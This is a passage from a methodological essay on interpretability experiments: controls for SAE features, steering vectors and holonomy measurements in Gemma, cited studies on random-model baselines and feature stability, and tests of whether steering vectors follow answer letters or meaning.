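| Real above shuffled, shuffled equal to random | The average score rises only when the labels or pairings are correct | One answer word, such as "Yes", always goes with the same label |
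| Real below shuffled | The two rules for choosing directions give different scores | One rule picks stronger features, or leads to measurements closer to ordinary activations |
| All equal | The experiment found no effect of the rule for choosing directions | The measurement is too noisy or too insensitive to find one |

Before testing whether real and shuffled directions score the same, the experimenter should decide how small a difference must be to count as none. A non-significant result is not enough to show equality, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a difference that exists. With Richards's threshold of 0.223 on the log scale, an interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.10 would support equality, while one from −0.30 to 0.40 would leave the question open. Even if the result supports equality, the scores may match because the shuffle left most of the real direction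 in place.

The Gemma reversal belongs in the fourth row.

### Four premises

To get from "real differs from shuffled" to "the model's geometry reflects meaning", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The real directions carry the meaning in question.
2. The shuffled directions lack it.
3. Nothing else that affects the measurement differs between them.
4. The measured property matters to the model.

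The first three controls together imply that meaning produces the difference. The fourth is needed because an instrument can record a difference that has no effect on what the model does.

The second premise often fails for sign-flipped vectors because of alignment leakage. It is also doubtful in the Gemma experiment, where every mixed-feature plane keeps one active feature. An experimenter can test this premise before steering by using each shuffled direction to sort held-out examples. If a shuffled direction separates sycophantic answers from honest ones much better than chance, or reliably sorts them backwards, it still contains information about the label.

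When a steering vector changes the model's answers, that change is direct evidence for the fourth premise. A geometric experiment needs a separate test to provide such evidence. For example, an experimenter could remove an activation's projection onto each plane and record how much the model's predictions worsen. If planes with low holonomy mattered more to the predictions than other planes of equal magnitude, it would be easier to argue that holonomy is relevant to the model.

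### Do SAE features carry meaning?

Researchers usually judge an SAE feature by whether somebody can describe what activates it. An SAE has thousands of features, so they use a language model to write each description from passages that activate the feature. A model then tries to recognise the feature's activity in other passages from the description. If it succeeds, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

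Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high automated interpretability score requires a trained model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted SAEs to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, features from the randomised copy, which had learned nothing from text, scored about as well as those from the trained original. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

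Scores did fall to about chance in a further control, where each occurrence of a word entered the trained model as a new random vector. In most of the randomised models' tests, "beetle" still entered as the same vector every time, and random layers can preserve that regularity. This may explain their higher scores, because an SAE can then devote an easily described feature to "beetle" even though the model has learned nothing about beetles. Heap and colleagues give toy examples in which random networks preserve or even sharpen this kind of structure, but they leave open which process explains their result.

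Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. The trained models' features therefore seem to be more abstract. Heap and colleagues argue that the usual score doesn't detect what training adds, and say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs miss it. Two earlier comparisons had found clearer differences between trained and random models, but one used one-layer models and the other used chess games.

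One control missing from the Gemma experiment is to randomise Gemma's weights, train a new SAE on the randomised model's activations, and measure active-feature and mixed-feature planes again. If the gap between the two kinds of plane were just as large, it could not depend on anything the model had learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their main tests used the same model and layer as Richards's (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B), but their SAEs had 73,728 features rather than about 16,000. In one version, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained the rest of the SAE. The best single feature for a concept then identified it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. With so many features, some will match a concept by chance.

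The fixed random directions did clearly worse on other tests. In one type of SAE, they explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. In another type, they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language people speak there. The fully trained version scored 0.72 to 0.74.

The closest match to full training came from a looser version, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, scored 0.88 for interpretability compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did at least as well on the editing test. But the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its start. That is about 29 times the typical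 cosine of a random direction in Gemma, so these directions are not really random. The experiment is good evidence that high scores on the standard tests are too easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues also interpret it this way, and do not present it as a verdict against SAEs.

The synthetic test is harder to dismiss because the correct directions were known. It used artificial activations made from 3,200 directions, some active far more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43%. Unlike real features, the artificial features were active independently of one another.

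### Features that reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity with the feature was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

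When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, even though the features could still get high interpretability scores. Stability therefore separates the trained model from the random one where the descriptions do not. In the trained model, removing stable features also damaged predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The factor of four roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often.)

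Building real planes only from stable features would strengthen the case for the first premise, because stable features seem less superficial. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 11.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for unstable features. The case would still be incomplete, since a feature for commas could also be stable.

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they span much the same subspace in every SAE. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane. Those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE can represent the same plane with different directions. An experimenter should therefore check whether the whole plane reappears, as well as the two directions. Richards's score depends on which directions represent a plane, so the same plane could score differently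 in two SAEs.

Some learned directions may be partly left over from the random initialization. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. In one training setup, features that corresponded to single neurons had moved almost completely away from their starting directions, while the other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. These were the encoder directions of transcoders, so the decoder directions of the Gemma SAE may behave differently. Anyone who saved the SAE's starting weights can easily check by comparing them with the trained ones.

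### Do pushes along SAE features have distinctive effects?

A feature could have a good description and reappear reliably even if the later layers don't depend on its direction. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, turning an activation towards a contrastive direction, such as English to Mandarin, changed the late layers at a much smaller angle than turning it towards an SAE feature did. The SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, in which SAE features had no consistent advantage over covariance-matched directions.

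There are two good replies. First, the random directions in those preliminary experiments were differences between real activations, which tend to lie along the directions where activations vary most, so behaving like them is not the same as behaving like isotropic noise. Second, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments with mixtures of two directions showed a slight difference between SAE features and random directions.

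The first premise is therefore plausible for carefully selected features. It is less plausible for the Gemma experiment, which selected features by activity alone. Contrastive directions might make better real planes, though they can encode an answer word as well as the intended meaning.

### Matching everything else

To repair the third premise, Richards proposes a follow-up experiment with four parts:

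- Match the control's activation strength to that of the active-feature plane.
- Hold the number of active features fixed, for example by comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair.
- Match how far the loops lie from the original activation, in the way that matters for curvature.
- Match or group planes by transport distortion, and also report versions of the score that measure only rotation.

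The first two parts have to go together. An inactive feature has a coefficient of zero, so a mixed-feature plane that includes one cannot match the strength of both directions in an active plane. The strongest active pair also leaves no equally strong pair for the control, so the experimenter has to stop always choosing the strongest. Suppose four active features have coefficients of 10, 9, 8 and 7. Choosing 10 and 9 leaves only 8 and 7 for the control. Pairing 10 with 7 and 9 with 8 gives two planes of almost equal strength, with sums of 17 and 17 and products of 70 and 72.

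Being able to choose among pairs also helps with displacement. A typical activation has thousands of active pairs, and some will already have almost the same in-plane magnitude, so the experimenter could compare those pairs with loops centred on the original activation.

Matching planes on distortion is riskier because the transport residual probably includes the rotation itself, so choosing planes with equal residuals could remove part of the effect. It would be safer to group planes by how unevenly layer 13 stretches them at the centre of the loop, a quantity the experimenter can calculate before transporting anything around the loop.

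If an experimenter matched the two planes on strength, number, displacement and distortion, each would have two active features of equal strength, close to the same activation. Nothing in the design would then make one plane more meaningful than the other. The protocol can show whether any of these four factors explains the reversal, but to test meaning, the experimenter must also vary how meaningful the planes are.

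### Crossing activity with relatedness

A factorial design could show whether meaning is responsible by testing every combination of two factors, the number of active features in a plane and whether their meanings are related. For example, a passage about beetles might have active features for insects, larvae and dates. The scores in the table are invented, and each of the last three columns is based on a different assumed cause.

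| Plane | Example | Only activity matters | Only relatedness matters | Relatedness matters between active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two active, related | insects, larvae | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two active, unrelated | insects, dates | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One active, related | insects, spiders | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One active, unrelated | insects, online scams | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None active, related | online scams, stolen passwords | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
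| None active, unrelated | online scams, musical keys | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Gemma experiment probably came close to comparing the first row with the fourth. The two strongest features in a passage may well have related meanings, while a randomly drawn inactive feature will hardly ever be related to its partner. That comparison gives 0.8 against 1.0 in all three columns, so it cannot distinguish the three causes. The full design can, because it compares related and unrelated pairs with the same number of active features.

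The experimenter needs a measure of relatedness that doesn't depend on the geometry. People could rate pairs of feature descriptions without seeing the coefficients or the holonomy scores. The cosine between two decoder directions would be a poor substitute, since the angle may affect holonomy directly. Related features probably have smaller angles between them and are active together more often, so the experimenter should match pairs on both. As a shuffled control, the experimenter can then permute the ratings among pairs with the same number of active features and similar angles and strengths.

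The last column is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Detecting it requires comparing two gaps, which takes more data than measuring one. If the gaps were independent and each as variable as the one in the Gemma experiment, an equally narrow interval would require twice as many passages, or 780. Measuring several pairs per cell in each passage would reduce that number.

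Relatedness is also only one aspect of meaning. "Insects" and "dates" may both be highly relevant to a passage without being closely related to each other, so finding no difference would not show that meaning is irrelevant.

### A plane with a known meaning

A positive control is a case in which the experimenter already knows that the thing of interest is present. For planes, a good candidate is the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle in calendar order. Let $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ be the average activation for day $k$, counting from 0 to 6. Two directions that span the plane are

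$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \sum_{k=0}^{6}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)\boldsymbol\mu_k, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \sum_{k=0}^{6}\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)\boldsymbol\mu_k$$

The experimenter can check that the plane represents the day of the week before measuring holonomy. Given "Two days after Monday is", the model should answer "Wednesday". Rotating the activation by a seventh of a circle (51.4 degrees) within the plane should change the answer to "Thursday". If it does, the plane represents the day and the model uses that information, which supports both the first and fourth premises.

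Shuffling the order of the days and recalculating the two directions fails as a control here. If the seven averages lie on a circle in one plane, every weighted sum in the formula also lies in that plane, because the weights add up to zero and cancel any shared offset. The shuffled plane is therefore identical to the real one, which is the most extreme form of alignment leakage, unless a sum cancels out completely or the two sums are parallel. A better control would apply the same formula to seven unrelated words that are about as common as the names of the days, and then match the resulting planes on magnitude.

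Nobody knows whether a meaningful plane should have more or less holonomy than these controls. But if the day plane's holonomy were indistinguishable from theirs, holonomy would probably not be sensitive to this kind of meaning, and a semantic explanation of the Gemma reversal would be harder to believe. The day plane is only one case, however many passages the experimenter uses, but the months of the year could supply another.

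Richards tested the instrument on synthetic cases with known answers, which included checking whether the rotation changes sign when the loop is reversed. Those tests are positive controls for the geometry. A plane like the days of the week would add a positive control for meaning, similar to the English-to-French vector in Luo and colleagues' steering study.

### Changing the answer encoding

A steering vector can beat both random and shuffled controls by making the model more likely to choose a particular answer letter. An experimenter can detect this by keeping the vector fixed and changing which letter stands for which answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used this test with NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

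The experimenters built their vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then tested the same vectors with the letters reassigned. Suppose a vector pushes from taboo towards expected, and A now means expected. The vector should favour A if it follows meaning, but still favour C if it follows the old letter.

The table gives average effects over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length. T, N and E stand for taboo, normal and expected.

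| Meanings of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T, N, E (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| E, T, N | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| N, E, T | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| N, T, E | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| T, E, N | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| E, N, T | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Letter and meaning always agree under the original assignment, so their effects can't be separated there. Under the other five assignments, the vectors had an average effect of 3.39 on the original letters and only 0.29 on the intended meanings.

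We can estimate how much of the original effect came from letters and how much from meaning. If the two influences add, averaging a column over all six assignments leaves one and cancels the other, because each meaning occurs with each letter equally often. This gives about 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning. The sum of 4.6 is almost exactly the original effect, so addition seems a reasonable description. If so, meaning was responsible for a little over a fifth of the effect.

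A sign-flip control would not have revealed this, because it scrambles the letters together with the meanings.

A was always in the first row, so the letters might also have represented positions on the screen. A second test therefore crossed six assignments of meanings, six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions. C, Z and 3 all count as the third symbol.

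| Model | Follows meaning | Follows symbol | Follows row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Symbols mattered more than rows in every model, and more than meaning in every model except Qwen. The effect on symbols was much weaker for X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 than for the letters used to build the vectors. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 for the original letters to 0.97 for X/Y/Z and 0.32 for 1/2/3. The vectors therefore mostly favoured the original letters, with some transfer to other symbols.

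Building the vector earlier in the prompt, before the answer options appeared, reduced its effect on the original letters from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But its effect on meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so this did not recover a strong semantic vector. Removing the part of the vector that most affects the choice of letter did not strengthen its effect on meaning either.

The result varies with the task as well as the model. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average again favoured letters under all five reassignments, and Qwen was again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the result favoured meaning under all five. That test used different layers and strengths, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Researchers therefore have to test whether each vector follows letters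 or meaning.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead even when the answer letters are not the cause. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 models and had judges rate their free-form answers from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised the rated sycophancy of the written answers by 1.11 points. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not detectably increase written refusals. Evidence that a direction affects the model's behaviour should therefore include the text the model writes.

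A geometric experiment could change the encoding by translating its passages. The experimenter would choose feature pairs that are active in both an English passage and its French translation, then measure the same planes in each. If the gap between active-feature and mixed-feature planes appeared only in English, it would probably depend on particular words or on the English text in general. A gap in both languages would be better evidence that meaning is responsible, provided the experimenter had also matched strength, number, displacement and distortion.
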